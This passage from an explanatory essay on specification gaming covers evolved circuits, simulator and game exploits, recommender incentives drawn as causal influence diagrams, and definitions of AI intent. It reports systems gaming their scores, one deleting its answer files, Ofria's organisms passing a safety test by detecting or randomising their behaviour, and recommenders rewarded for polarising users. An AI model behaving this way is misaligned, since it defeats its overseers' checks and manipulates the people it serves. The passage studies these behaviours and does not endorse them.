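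Bird and Layzell write that the radio determined its relation to, "and knowledge of, the world", and they call it epistemically autonomous. This is the theorist Peter Cariani's term for devices that are not limited to the information channels an experimenter has specified. It fairly describes how the sensor came about, since selection settled what the circuit would respond to. But "knowledge" here means only that the circuit is sensitive to radio waves, which is much less than representing a PC.

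Moving the board to another room would apply the adaptation test directly. Bird and Layzell do not report doing so, but the result is fairly predictable from the circuit's construction. The aerial would pick up whatever signals were present, and the output would follow them. If there were no suitable signal near 25 kHz, the score would fall, and no part of the circuit could detect the loss and start generating an oscillation instead. An engineer who had built the receiver deliberately would know that it depended on the PC's signal and would move the PC with it.

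Other evolved circuits have failed in this way. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, evolved a pulse generator on one modern chip and loaded it onto three others of the same model. Two gave no measurable output, and the third ran at a completely different frequency. Strongly heating the original chip raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output dropped to zero. Normal behaviour returned when the chip cooled. Whitley and colleagues also cite early findings that temperature, humidity and even nearby FM radio stations could become necessary for a circuit to work.

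If the genetic algorithm kept running in the new room, it might find another source or a true oscillator, much as Thompson's population recovered on new silicon. This fits Kenton and colleagues' point about boundaries, because the circuit and the process that creates it can together adapt even when the finished circuit alone cannot.

### Pask's ear and the limits of simulation

Bird and Layzell knew of only one earlier device that had acquired a sensor in this way. In 1958 the British cybernetician Gordon Pask put small platinum electrodes into a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and passed a limited current through it. Threads of iron grew where the most current flowed between the electrodes, and threads that carried no current dissolved. Pask rewarded the behaviour he wanted by increasing the current, which let the threads grow more but did not specify their form.

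The growing threads were sensitive to vibration, temperature, magnetic fields and the chemistry of the solution. Pask trained one assembly in about half a day to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone, without giving it a microphone. He grew others that detected magnetism or differences in acidity.

Bird and Layzell argue that a device can acquire a new sensor through selection only if it is in the physical world and its parts have no fixed roles and respond to many kinds of stimulus. They conclude that this is practically impossible in simulation. A programmer has to specify how each stimulus changes the state of each simulated sensor, and includes only the features of the environment that seem relevant, to keep the computation manageable. Selection can then choose only from interactions the programmer has supplied. A simulation of Layzell's board that left out the PCs would not produce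 a radio, however many generations it ran.

This argument is convincing as a claim about new physical channels. The simulated oscilloscope is not a counterexample, because it worked only after the researchers had discovered the dependency and written it into the simulation. Simulated evolution can still produce surprises, since a programmer can write every rule of a simulator without working out everything the rules permit in combination, and selection has often exposed errors in simulators' physics. Bird and colleagues compare this kind of novelty to forming new words from a fixed alphabet, and new physical channels to adding letters to the alphabet. They call it "undecided and controversial" whether pure computation can ever add letters.

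One complication is that every simulation runs on a physical computer, which emits radio signals. The evolved radio was apparently picking up such signals from ordinary PCs. Raspberry Pi magazine describes how hobbyists turned the small computer's clock oscillator, which is meant to time other devices, into a low-power radio transmitter. A program can therefore have physical effects that are not part of the world it simulates.

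Selection could act on those effects only if they also changed the score. In an ordinary simulation they do not, because digital hardware rounds small variations in voltage to 0 or 1. A deterministic program therefore gives the same result whatever the temperature or surrounding radio waves. In Layzell's set-up, the score was calculated directly from the measured voltage, so anything that affected the voltage could also affect the score.

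The protection therefore comes from the calculation being closed, and it weakens when the score depends on anything outside the calculation. If a genetic algorithm rewards simulated robots partly for using little computing time, the processor's temperature and the other programs running on the machine can affect the score, even though neither is part of the simulated world. If robots differ in how they affect those conditions, selection could act on that difference. The same applies if the score includes a camera reading, a reply over a network or a person's judgement.

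## Simulator and game bugs found by evolution and reinforcement learning

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected first-hand accounts of evolutionary algorithms surprising the researchers who ran them, often by exploiting an error in a simulator. They chose 32 stories from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so it can't show how often this happens. Many of the stories give enough detail to work out what an evolved system could sense and what it would have needed to know to cheat on purpose.

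The experiments below date from 1994 to 2019, and their networks were small by current standards. Unlike some language models, none of these networks could read the simulator's code.

### Energy from errors in the physics

Karl Sims's virtual creatures of 1994 had bodies of connected blocks, controlled by small neural networks that received signals from the limbs and set the torque at the joints. Sims's *Evolved Virtual Creatures* describes how a supercomputer ran a genetic algorithm on several hundred creatures at a time, testing each at a task such as swimming.

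Some swimmers in Sims's simulator reached unrealistic speeds by rapidly twitching small body parts. The simulator advanced in short time steps using Euler's method, which treats the rate of change at the start of each step as constant throughout the step. This is nearly accurate for slow movements, but during a fast twitch the rate can change a lot within one step. The accumulated errors gave the creatures energy that had no physical source.

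A weight on a frictionless spring shows how strongly simulation error can depend on speed. The spring's energy should stay constant, but Euler's method multiplies it at every step by 1 + (ωΔt)², where ω is the angular frequency and Δt is the step length. If ωΔt is 0.01, the energy grows by about 11% over 1,000 steps. If the spring oscillates ten times as fast, the energy grows about 21,000-fold. Sims's creatures were more complicated than a spring and moved through simulated water, but the errors in their simulation also built up with faster motion. A creature that twitched slightly faster than its parents would probably have swum slightly faster too, so selection could have developed the exploit gradually.

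To exploit the bug on purpose, a creature would have to represent that its world advances in steps and that the update formula mishandles fast motion. Its limb signals carried no information about either. A repeating signal to one small joint would be enough to produce the twitch, even without any information about the water. After Sims fixed the bug, creatures evolved other ways to swim, though no individual had to adapt.

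Nick Cheney and colleagues later evolved the bodies of soft robots in a simulator that automatically used shorter time steps for robots with more cells, on the assumption that they were less stable. Evolution reduced some robots to only a few cells, which made the steps long. Lehman and colleagues explain that the lowest cells could then sink into the ground between steps, before the simulator detected a collision. The physics engine corrected the overlap by pushing the robot upwards, and the repeated pushes made it vibrate and drift quickly across the floor.

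This exploit depended on the creature's body. The number of cells was fixed before its simulated life began, so the creature made no decision in which it could have used knowledge of the time step. Evolution could select small bodies without any knowledge of the rule linking cell count to step length, because some small-bodied creatures happened to travel faster. The researchers removed the exploit by increasing the damping on contact with the ground, raising the minimum body size and changing how the simulator calculated the time step.

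### One extreme move

In 1997, students in Risto Miikkulainen's artificial intelligence class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. One entry was an evolved neural network that took the board position as input and output the coordinates of its next move. It evolved to make its first move extremely far away, which won many games. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, and so forfeited the match.

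A distant move is rewarded only if it makes the board too large for the opponent's computer to store. A stone 50 squares from the others wastes a turn, and so does one 500 squares away if the computer can still store the larger board. Selection therefore cannot reach this exploit by gradually increasing the distance.

The necessary jump was easy because the network's output units had an exponential activation function. A total input of 3 gives a coordinate of about 20, while an input of 10 gives about 22,000. A square board of that width has roughly 485 million squares, which at one byte each would have exceeded the memory of most personal computers in 1997. A moderate change in a few connection strengths could therefore turn an ordinary move into one that crashed the opponent.

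To use this strategy deliberately, the network would have needed to know how the opponent stores the board and how much memory it has, but it received neither piece of information. Always opening with an enormous coordinate works regardless of what is on the board, but it would fail against a program that stored only the occupied squares. Lehman and colleagues do not describe such a match, but the network's input would not have distinguished this opponent from the others.

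In a 1997 experiment, Robert Feldt evolved controllers for aircraft brakes. The controllers adjusted the pressure on two drums attached to a cable that brought aircraft to a stop as they landed on a carrier. He expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. Some of them created forces too large for the computer to store, so the value overflowed and rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded no stress on the aircraft or its pilot.

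A large force that did not overflow would presumably have damaged the simulated aircraft and scored badly. The exploit therefore had to appear by accident, like the first tap of the hidden button. The accident was probably not very rare, because controllers that apply extreme forces are common before selection begins.

A lucky action can raise scores without being favoured by selection. GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty computer programs, compared each candidate's output with a correct answer in a text file. One candidate deleted the answer files, and the scoring program then gave perfect marks to that candidate and all its peers. Because the candidate gained no advantage over the others, selection could not favour the code that had caused the deletion.

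### The blinking platforms in Q*bert

In the Atari game Q*bert, the player hops between platforms and avoids enemies. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used an evolution strategy to train a network to play it. In each round, the algorithm made 798 copies of the current network, added random noise to each copy's weights and let each play one episode. It then moved the current network towards a weighted average of the 50 highest scorers.

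The network had about 1.7 million parameters. Its input was four recent 84-by-84-pixel greyscale images of the screen, which covered about a quarter of a second of play, and it had no other memory.

The researchers trained three networks on Q*bert for 10 hours each, using 400 processors per run, and tested each finished network in 30 episodes. The networks averaged 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137. The best one had averaged 8,000 at an earlier checkpoint. Lehman and colleagues reported a previous record of around 24,000.

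The network with the highest average score completed the first level and then jumped between platforms, apparently at random. Instead of starting the next level, the game made the platforms blink and rapidly added points, up to nearly a million by the end of the episode. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why. According to Lehman and colleagues, even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, were unaware of the bug.

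To exploit the bug deliberately, an agent would have had to represent some link between how it finished the first level and the game's failure to move on, and apparently no person knew what that link was. The trained network only had to produce suitable jumps in response to the images it received, and once the platforms were blinking, almost any movement seemed to earn points.

The results also suggest that the network learned a brittle habit. The researchers began each test episode with a random delay of up to 30 idle actions. With the same weights, the network missed the bug in 22 of the 30 episodes and got a low score. An agent that represented the trigger might still have reached it after a different start. This isn't conclusive, because the trigger may depend on timing that even a well-informed player could not control.

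With the policy gradient in the earlier desk example, a larger reward produces a larger update. The evolution strategy instead uses only the ranking of the 798 scores. With the weights that Chrabaszcz and colleagues used, the top scorer contributes about 8% of the average, whether it wins by one point or a million. A single lucky episode therefore moves the network only slightly towards the bug. For the exploit to become established, nearby networks have to find it again in later rounds.

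The same paper describes another Q*bert strategy that offers smaller and more frequent rewards. The player waits until an enemy is close and jumps off the edge. The enemy follows, and the player earns points for killing it, then repeats the process. Chrabaszcz and colleagues report that the player loses a life by jumping but gains a new one from the points. Lehman and colleagues instead report that a bug stops the game from counting the lost life. In either case, even one successful jump adds points, and a network that repeats it more reliably gets a higher score. The network could follow the rule "jump off when the enemy is adjacent" using only what was on the screen, without representing how the game counts lives.

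### Box surfing in hide-and-seek

Some exploits take far more preparation. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each time step, seekers earned 1 point if they could see any hider and lost 1 if they could not, and hiders received the opposite. Agents received no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

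The agents trained against one another with proximal policy optimisation, a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. On average over three runs, hiders began building forts from boxes after about 25 million games. After another 75 million, seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and 10 million games later the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them in place. The researchers thought this would be the last strategy to emerge.

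After about 380 million games, however, the seekers began dragging a box to a locked ramp, climbing the ramp onto the box and riding it to the fort. A person standing on a box cannot pull it along the floor, but in the simulator, an agent's movement action applied a force to its own body whether or not it was touching the ground, and the grab action tied the agent to the box. An agent could therefore move a box while standing on it and holding it. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* reports that after 458 million games, the hiders learned to lock the boxes first.

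A seeker would have been extremely unlikely to discover this without earlier training. Suppose it has to do four things in one game: drag a box to a ramp, climb onto the box, keep hold of it and move towards the fort. If it did each independently in 1% of games, it would do all four in one game in 100 million. If earlier training had raised three of the probabilities to 30%, it would do all four in about one game in 3,700. These probabilities are invented, but the first three stages of training did reward moving boxes, climbing ramps and approaching hiders. All the agents also shared one network, with an input for their role, so seekers could use box-handling skills that had first earned rewards for hiders.

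The seekers also had much better information than the Q*bert player. Each agent received the positions and velocities of objects and other agents in its field of view, and had 30 range sensors and a memory that persisted over time. A seeker could have represented where the ramp was, and perhaps that a box would move with the seeker.

A seeker that had learned to drag boxes and approach hiders on the ground may have surfed simply by doing the same on top of a box. An agent on the ground moves a box by grabbing it and pushing itself in the desired direction. The same actions work on top of the box, because the simulator does not check whether the agent is on the ground. The trip to the ramp is harder to explain this way, because it takes the seeker away from the fort and is rewarded only later.

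Baker and colleagues tested whether the agents' skills carried over to other tasks, and the results do not suggest a broadly reusable model of the arena. Agents trained on hide-and-seek did slightly better than the comparison agents on three of five tasks. In one of the other two, an agent watched boxes slide behind a wall, and a newly trained classifier then predicted from the agent's memory how many had gone each way. Agents trained only to seek out unfamiliar situations did slightly better on this task than the hide-and-seek agents. Igor Mordatch, one of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine that it was unclear whether the agents organised knowledge in a humanlike way. None of these tests changed the faulty force rule to see whether a trained seeker would stop surfing, which would have been the most direct check.

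Training also used some information that the finished policy did not have. A separate network estimated future rewards from the full state of the arena, including objects the agents could not see. When the researchers restricted this network to what the agents could see, the agents never progressed beyond using ramps with the same amount of training compute.

Other exploits in the same project needed less preparation. Packt Hub reports that hiders pushed ramps out of the arena by exploiting the simulation of contact between objects, and that seekers launched themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Before the researchers added a penalty for leaving the play area, a few hiders learned to take a box and run away forever.

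### When a cue is enough

An experiment by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune shows that an observer can misjudge what a network has learned. They wanted to evolve networks that could learn during their lives which objects were food and which were poison. They changed the edible objects every generation so that a network could not inherit the answer. But high-scoring networks evolved that had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input.

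The researchers had always alternated food and poison. If eating had just brought a reward, the networks refused the next object and ate the one after that. From its score alone, such a network would appear to distinguish food from poison. Randomising the order solved the problem.

Charles Ofria's digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, evolved behaviour that looks like deception. Ofria wanted to stop them from evolving to replicate faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, he paused the system, measured the mutant in a separate test environment and removed it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level at first and then began to rise.

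The test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs. Selection removed organisms that replicated quickly on those inputs and left those that stopped replicating when they received them, so organisms that replicated quickly on other inputs passed the test. Such an organism needs an internal state that distinguishes the test inputs from others, so it represents the inputs in a minimal sense. It does not need to represent that anyone is testing it, or what happens to organisms that fail.

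Ofria then removed the cue by drawing the test inputs at random from the same distribution as the normal ones. Replication rates still rose. The organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up replication. One that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and, if it passed, a 50% chance of replicating faster afterwards. This strategy works even if the organism cannot recognise the test. Ofria solved the problem by tracking replication rates down each line of descent and removing any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors in the normal environment.

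### Exploiting a learned model

In all these cases, the system exploited rules that people had written. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, trained a neural network to imitate a computer game, then evolved a controller inside the imitation. In the game, which is based on Doom, monsters throw fireballs from across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

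The system had three parts. One network compressed each image from the game into 64 numbers. A second, the model, had a memory and learned from 10,000 episodes of random play to predict the next set of numbers and whether the player would die. The third, the controller, multiplied the compressed image and the model's memory by 1,088 adjustable weights to choose whether the player moved left, moved right or stayed still. An evolution strategy tested 64 controllers per generation, each in 16 episodes inside the model.

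In early experiments, a controller moved so that the model's monsters never fired during some episodes. Even when a fireball had started to form, the controller's movements could make it disappear. The monsters in the real game did not behave like this. The model had learned from a limited sample of play, and the controller had found situations in which the model's predictions were wrong in the player's favour.

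Ha and Schmidhuber then varied the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it samples from its predicted outcomes. They evolved controllers at five temperatures and tested them in the real game.

| Temperature | Average score inside the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

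Controllers that did almost perfectly inside the low-temperature models scored slightly lower in the real game than a player moving at random, who averaged 210. The score in the bottom row of the table is still above the level needed to solve the task.

Ha and Schmidhuber explain that at temperature 0.10 the model's monsters never fired, whatever the player did, because the model kept producing the same type of outcome. Any controller would have survived, so evolution did not favour one that could dodge, and the score at this setting is not good evidence of an exploit. The evidence for active exploitation is their observation that particular movements suppressed the fireballs. With more randomness, those movements worked less reliably, but too much randomness made the model too difficult to learn from.

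Unlike Sims's swimmers, this controller had access to a predictive model. It chose movements directly from the model's memory, which contained information about what was likely to happen next. It therefore came close to representing the dependency it exploited, in which certain positions stopped the monsters from firing. But that dependency existed only inside the model, and nothing in the controller's input indicated where the model differed from the game. The controller could exploit the dependency without that information, which a deliberate cheat would have needed, because its fixed weights steered the model's memory into harmless states.

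Access to the model's state also made exploitation easier, because the controller could respond to details that had no counterpart in the real room. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's internal memory, when an ordinary player sees only the screen.

The model overestimated how long the controller would survive. Sutton's maze agents could correct an overestimate by walking the route, but the controller in the Doom experiment never played the real game during training, so there were no real results to correct the model. For more complicated tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber propose alternating between letting the controller explore the real environment and training the model on what happens there.

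## A post recommender drawn as a causal influence diagram

The exploits in simulators depended on errors in code, but a score can also depend on a person behaving normally. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes an algorithm that picks posts for a user and earns its reward from clicks. Its designers want posts that suit the user's interests. Polarising posts might also raise the score, by changing the user's opinions so that the clicks are easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues use a diagram to work out when an algorithm would gain from doing this.

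### Nodes, arrows and numbers

A causal influence diagram is a graph whose arrows stand for causal influence. A square decision node marks what the agent chooses, here the posts, and a diamond-shaped utility node marks what it is scored on, here the clicks. All other nodes are structure nodes, drawn as circles. The simplest version of the example has only one, the user's opinion. Posts affect opinion, and posts and opinion both affect clicks. An arrow into a decision node specifically shows what information the agent has when it chooses.

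Calculations also require a function for each node except the decision. This function determines the node's value from its parents' values (parents are the nodes with arrows into it) and a random input that represents everything outside the diagram. The agent supplies the function for the decision, which is called the policy.

Suppose the recommender runs one user's feed for a month. The first three weeks shape the user's opinion, and the score is the click rate in the last week. Political posts polarise the user and apolitical posts do not. The click rates below are invented.

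| User in the last week | Political posts | Apolitical posts |
|---|---|---|
| Polarised | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Unpolarised | 0.4 | 0.5 |

If the recommender must show one kind of post all month, political posts earn 0.8 and apolitical posts earn 0.5, so the optimal policy is to show political posts.

The intervention do(D = d) sets the decision D to a chosen value d, and O_d is the opinion the user would then have. Everitt and colleagues also need a nested counterfactual, U_{O_d}, in which d affects the clicks U only through the opinion. If d is the apolitical feed, U_{O_d} is the click rate of a user who sees political posts in the last week but has the opinion they would have had after an apolitical feed. This rate is 0.4 in the table. A designer could measure it by showing apolitical posts for three weeks and political posts in the fourth.

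### When control of a variable pays

An instrumental control incentive on a variable X means, roughly, that the decision affects the score by way of X. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, give the definition with all its conditions. For every optimal policy π*, there must be some situation pa that the agent can find itself in, and some alternative decision d, such that

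E[U_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E[U | pa],

where both averages assume that the agent follows π*. In the example, the right-hand side is 0.8. Holding the opinion as apolitical posts would leave it changes this to 0.4, so there is an instrumental control incentive on opinion.

The diagram alone shows where such an incentive is possible. Everitt and colleagues prove that some choice of numbers creates an incentive on X if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to a utility node. Even with such a path, other numbers may not create the incentive. For example, there would be no incentive on opinion if polarised and unpolarised users clicked at the same rates.

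The definition leaves out side effects. If political posts also made the user argue at dinner, and the arguments didn't affect clicks, there would be no incentive on the arguments, however reliably the policy caused them. The definition also leaves out things the agent would benefit from changing but can't. Carey and colleagues give the example of a chess program, which would always benefit from its opponent's immediate resignation but usually has no move that causes it.

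An agent can have an incentive to control a user's opinion even when it gains by keeping that opinion unchanged. Suppose polarised users clicked political posts at a rate of only 0.45. The best policy would then be the apolitical feed, with a click rate of 0.5. If a user shown that feed instead had the opinion produced by a political feed, the click rate would be 0.3, so the agent still has an incentive to control opinion.

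### When a decision depends on a variable

There is a response incentive on a variable X if every optimal policy responds to X. A policy responds to X if setting X to some value x would change the decision D for at least one value ε of the random inputs, so that D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε).

Suppose that half the users are stubborn, meaning that political posts never polarise them. These users click political posts at a rate of 0.4 and apolitical posts at a rate of 0.5. If browsing records reveal which users are stubborn, the recommender can show them apolitical posts and show everyone else political ones, for an average click rate of 0.65. Showing everyone political posts gives an average of 0.6. Every optimal policy therefore uses the browsing record, so there is a response incentive on the record and on the stubbornness that shaped it.

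The diagram admits a response incentive on a variable X if and only if a path of arrows still leads from X to the decision after the arrows into the decision from unhelpful observations are removed. An observation is unhelpful if it carries no further information about the utility, given the decision and the other observations. For example, if the recommender also saw a randomly assigned account number, the arrow from that number to the decision would be removed.

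Everitt and colleagues apply this to a hypothetical university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school an applicant attended, the school affects the grades, and gender affects neither school nor grades. The diagram admits a response incentive on race but not on gender, even though the predictor receives gender and not race. A predictor that stores only each school's average grade would respond to race in this sense without representing it.

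*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a recommender that knows whether a user prefers comedy or drama and can show comedy, drama or addictive content. The user watches anything that matches the preference and anything addictive. Matching the preference is therefore optimal, but so is showing everyone addictive content regardless of preference. Everitt and colleagues' definition requires every optimal policy to respond to the preference, so there is no response incentive on it, even though a recommender trained on this task might well learn to use it.

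### A planner with a missing arrow

Suppose a planner has the right click rates but its diagram lacks the arrow from posts to opinion. It assumes the user will stay unpolarised, so it predicts 0.4 for the political feed and 0.5 for the apolitical one. It chooses the apolitical feed and gets 0.5, as it predicted, so like the planner at the desk, it has no evidence of its error.

A learner rewarded by real clicks can learn to choose the political feed, which scores 0.8. Let p be its probability of choosing that feed. With the same one-number policy as the learner at the desk, the average change in θ per user is α · p(1 − p) · (0.8 − 0.5). With α = 0.1, p takes about 3,600 updates to rise from 1% to 50%. The learner comes to favour the political feed because it is scored after the user's opinion has changed. If it received credit only for the click on each post, the early political posts would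 count against choosing that feed, since an unpolarised user clicks them less often than apolitical ones.

Both cases have the same path through opinion, and therefore the same incentive. The definitions refer to optimal policies in the true diagram and don't depend on what a particular policy represents. The planner has an explicit model and doesn't polarise anybody. The trained learner's policy is close to optimal, but it is a single number with no variable for opinion.

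The planner's own diagram has no path from posts to opinion, so analysing that diagram would show no incentive on opinion. An analysis should therefore state which diagram it uses. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* uses diagrams for the structure that a learning algorithm optimises, and notes that this may differ from the true causal structure. It also notes that an algorithm that learns only from samples of experience, and never sees the rule by which its environment overrides actions, can still learn a different policy for each rule. Similarly, the recommender's policy can depend on how posts change opinions even if the recommender never observes this. Users who are easily polarised produce different rewards from users who are not, and training on those rewards produces a different policy.

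Carey and colleagues say that incentive analysis predicts behaviour, though imperfectly, by assuming that the agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it. For a trained system, being "smart enough" can simply mean that it trained for long enough and tried the relevant behaviour during training, as with the hidden button.

The analysis also requires someone to know which arrows to draw. Everitt and colleagues accept this limitation, and add that the arrows often follow from the designers' choices about the agent and its objective. That is reasonable for a recommender, since its designers know that people read the posts. The analysis would not have helped Layzell, because his diagram of the evolving oscillator would have had no node for the nearby PCs.

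### Changing the rule before or after training

Kenton and colleagues test for agency by asking whether a system would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. The result depends on when the world changes. A pre-policy intervention happens before the agent settles on a policy, so the policy can take account of the change. A post-policy intervention happens afterwards, when the policy can no longer change. The thermostat adapts to a rewired heater only if the rewiring is a pre-policy intervention.

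Suppose users become immune to polarisation. If this happens before training, political posts earn 0.4 and apolitical posts 0.5, so the learner settles on apolitical posts. If it happens after training, the frozen policy keeps showing political posts and earns 0.4, 0.1 less than it could. By this test, the agent is again the training process rather than the frozen policy, and the training process influences opinion in a goal-directed way.

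The planner with the missing arrow is the opposite case. It has a model, because it would adapt to different click rates if someone gave it the new figures. But it isn't trying to influence users' opinions, because it shows apolitical posts whether or not users can be polarised. Having a model and influencing opinion in a goal-directed way are therefore separate properties.

Kenton and colleagues turn this into a procedure. For each node, they add a second node for its mechanism, which is the rule that connects it to its parents. The mechanism of the decision is the policy. They then change one mechanism at a time and see whether the policy changes. To test whether a variable is valuable in itself or only as a means, they repeat this after cutting its effects on later variables. If opinion no longer affected clicks, the policy would no longer respond to changes in how posts affect opinion,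 so opinion was only a means. Clicks have no later effects to cut in the diagram, and the policy still responds to changes in how they depend on the posts, so clicks are valuable in themselves.

With a reward-trained system, each change to a mechanism requires retraining, which takes a lot of compute for a large model. The proof that the procedure recovers the correct diagram also assumes that the agent behaves optimally after every change. Real training may fail to find the best policy, so an unchanged policy doesn't prove that the variable had no influence on training.

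### Scoring predicted clicks

Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the incentive by rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead of actual clicks. A separately trained model would estimate how the user would respond to each post if their opinions had not changed. Real opinions could still change, but no path would lead from the changed opinions to the score. With the figures above, the model would predict 0.4 for political posts and 0.5 for apolitical ones, so the recommender would show apolitical posts.

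This works only if the predictions are about the original user. Everitt and colleagues warn that the model must not include the effect of earlier posts on the user's opinions, and suggest training it on how many clicks each post would get if offered individually. If the designers instead trained it on ordinary records, in which the people who saw political feeds had become polarised, the model could predict 0.8 for a political feed, and the recommender would again choose political posts.

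Kenton and colleagues point out that the ordinary diagram looks the same in both cases. In their version, when past behaviour has shaped the click model, there is an arrow from the mechanism for opinion to the mechanism for the score, and another from there to the policy. If people reacted differently to political posts, the records would differ, which would change the predictions and therefore the trained recommender. They conclude that this casts doubt on reading incentives from the ordinary diagram alone, and that doing so is reliable only when nothing else influences the mechanisms of the non-decision nodes. Their objection is convincing because training on past records is common. Everitt and colleagues' theorem is still correct, but it can give false reassurance about a system if the diagram is incomplete.

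Drawing the agent's boundary in the wrong place can cause a similar mistake. In actor-critic learning, a critic estimates the reward of each action and an actor takes the action that the critic rates highest. Kenton and colleagues report Paul Christiano's objection that one could draw the critic as the only agent and score it on the accuracy of its estimates. That diagram shows no incentive to influence the world or the reward, although the actor and critic together are obviously trying to do so. The incentive reappears if one treats them as a single agent. Kenton and colleagues accept more generally that whether a variable counts as a decision or a utility depends on which other variables are in the diagram.

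### Whether the recommender intends to polarise

None of these definitions settles whether the recommender intends to polarise its users. Ward and colleagues propose a test based on an agent's reasons for its choice. The agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would be just as good with that outcome guaranteed. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would not want to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so destroying the car was a side effect.

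By this test, whether the recommender intends to polarise the user depends on its alternatives. If it can choose only between the political and apolitical feeds, it does not intend to, because the apolitical feed would earn only 0.3 even if polarisation were guaranteed, while the political feed earns 0.8. The result changes if the recommender can also choose a mixed feed, with apolitical posts for three weeks and political posts in the last week. The mixed feed normally earns 0.4, but it would earn 0.8 if polarisation were guaranteed, the same as the political feed. Compared with the mixed feed, then, the recommender does intend to polarise the user. Ward and colleagues' full definition makes this dependence explicit by comparing the policy with a chosen set of alternatives.

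Intention provably has the same graphical criterion as an instrumental control incentive. An agent can intend an outcome only if a path of arrows leads from its decision through that outcome to its utility. The two concepts differ because intention concerns the agent's reasons for choosing its actual policy, which need not be optimal.

In one version of their definition, the diagram represents the agent's beliefs. They use a well-known philosophical example in which Louis, driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car through nerves and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian. By this definition, the planner with the missing arrow cannot intend to polarise anyone, because it doesn't believe that posts affect opinion. The one-number learner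 has no beliefs for the diagram to represent, so the definition can't straightforwardly apply to it.

Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural version, which tests only whether the system changes its policy when someone fixes the outcome in advance. The two versions give the same result if the system remains optimal under every intervention and gives up its original policy when another is equally good. A reward-trained learner doesn't reliably give up its original policy in a tie. If every user were polarised regardless of the feed, the political and mixed feeds would both earn 0.8, and the learner could end up with either. A small penalty for each political post would break the tie.

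They apply the behavioural version to CoinRun, the game in which a program learned to run to the right-hand edge when its designers wanted it to fetch the coin. When researchers put the coin directly in front of that program, it carried on to the end of the level, so by this test it had not intended to get the coin. A program trained with coins in many places went for the coin instead, and passed. A trained program can pass this test without further learning if the change is visible on its screen. The one-number recommender receives no information about its users, so it cannot pass once training ends.

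Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, it told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. This change in advice is evidence that it had intended the user to seek help.

Another of their examples gives a much less plausible result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that the added sentence changed how it weighed being helpful against being harmless. In either case, the sentence meant to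 fix the outcome also changed something else. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) builds benchmarks on the same definition to check whether language models have consistent intentions. Its results could have the same problem wherever a prompt both fixes an outcome and gives the model new information.

There is still no agreed formal definition of intent. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls this an open problem and mentions that a standard textbook on multi-agent systems describes the attempt to define it as "the road to hell". *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes the definition of intent in Ward's account of deception as behavioural rather than mentalistic. It then assesses intent by asking whether causing an outcome is the reason for an algorithm's structure. By that test, a recommender does not polarise its users intentionally if its designers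 built it to get clicks and never considered opinions.

In *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, Ashton and Franklin (2025) are more willing to attribute intent. They compare a model-free policy to human habit, which many philosophers regard as intentional even when the person does not deliberate. They also argue that someone who intends an end intends the necessary means. On this view, a recommender built to maximise engagement might intend to alter its users' preferences if engagement depends on altering them.

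One legal definition that Ashton and Franklin consider requires the agent to believe that its action might bring about the result. They suggest that training could substitute for this belief, because experience has shaped the policy towards actions that make the result more likely, but admit that this may be "stretching belief too far". Their more cautious conclusion is that a model-free agent may count as intentional only when considered together with its training environment. This is close to Kenton and colleagues' view that much of a simple agent's goal-directedness comes from the process that created it. Ashton and Franklin's conclusion also means that the recommender could not explain why it shows political posts. Someone with a model of its users, and preferably access to its training environment, would have to work that out.

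## An off switch in a gridworld: how learning algorithms respond to interruption

If a supervisor's interruptions reduce a learner's reward, training may favour behaviour that prevents them, even though the learner has no information about who intervenes or why. Whether this happens depends on the learning algorithm, and researchers have proved which algorithms do this for simple learners.

### A robot that learns to stay indoors

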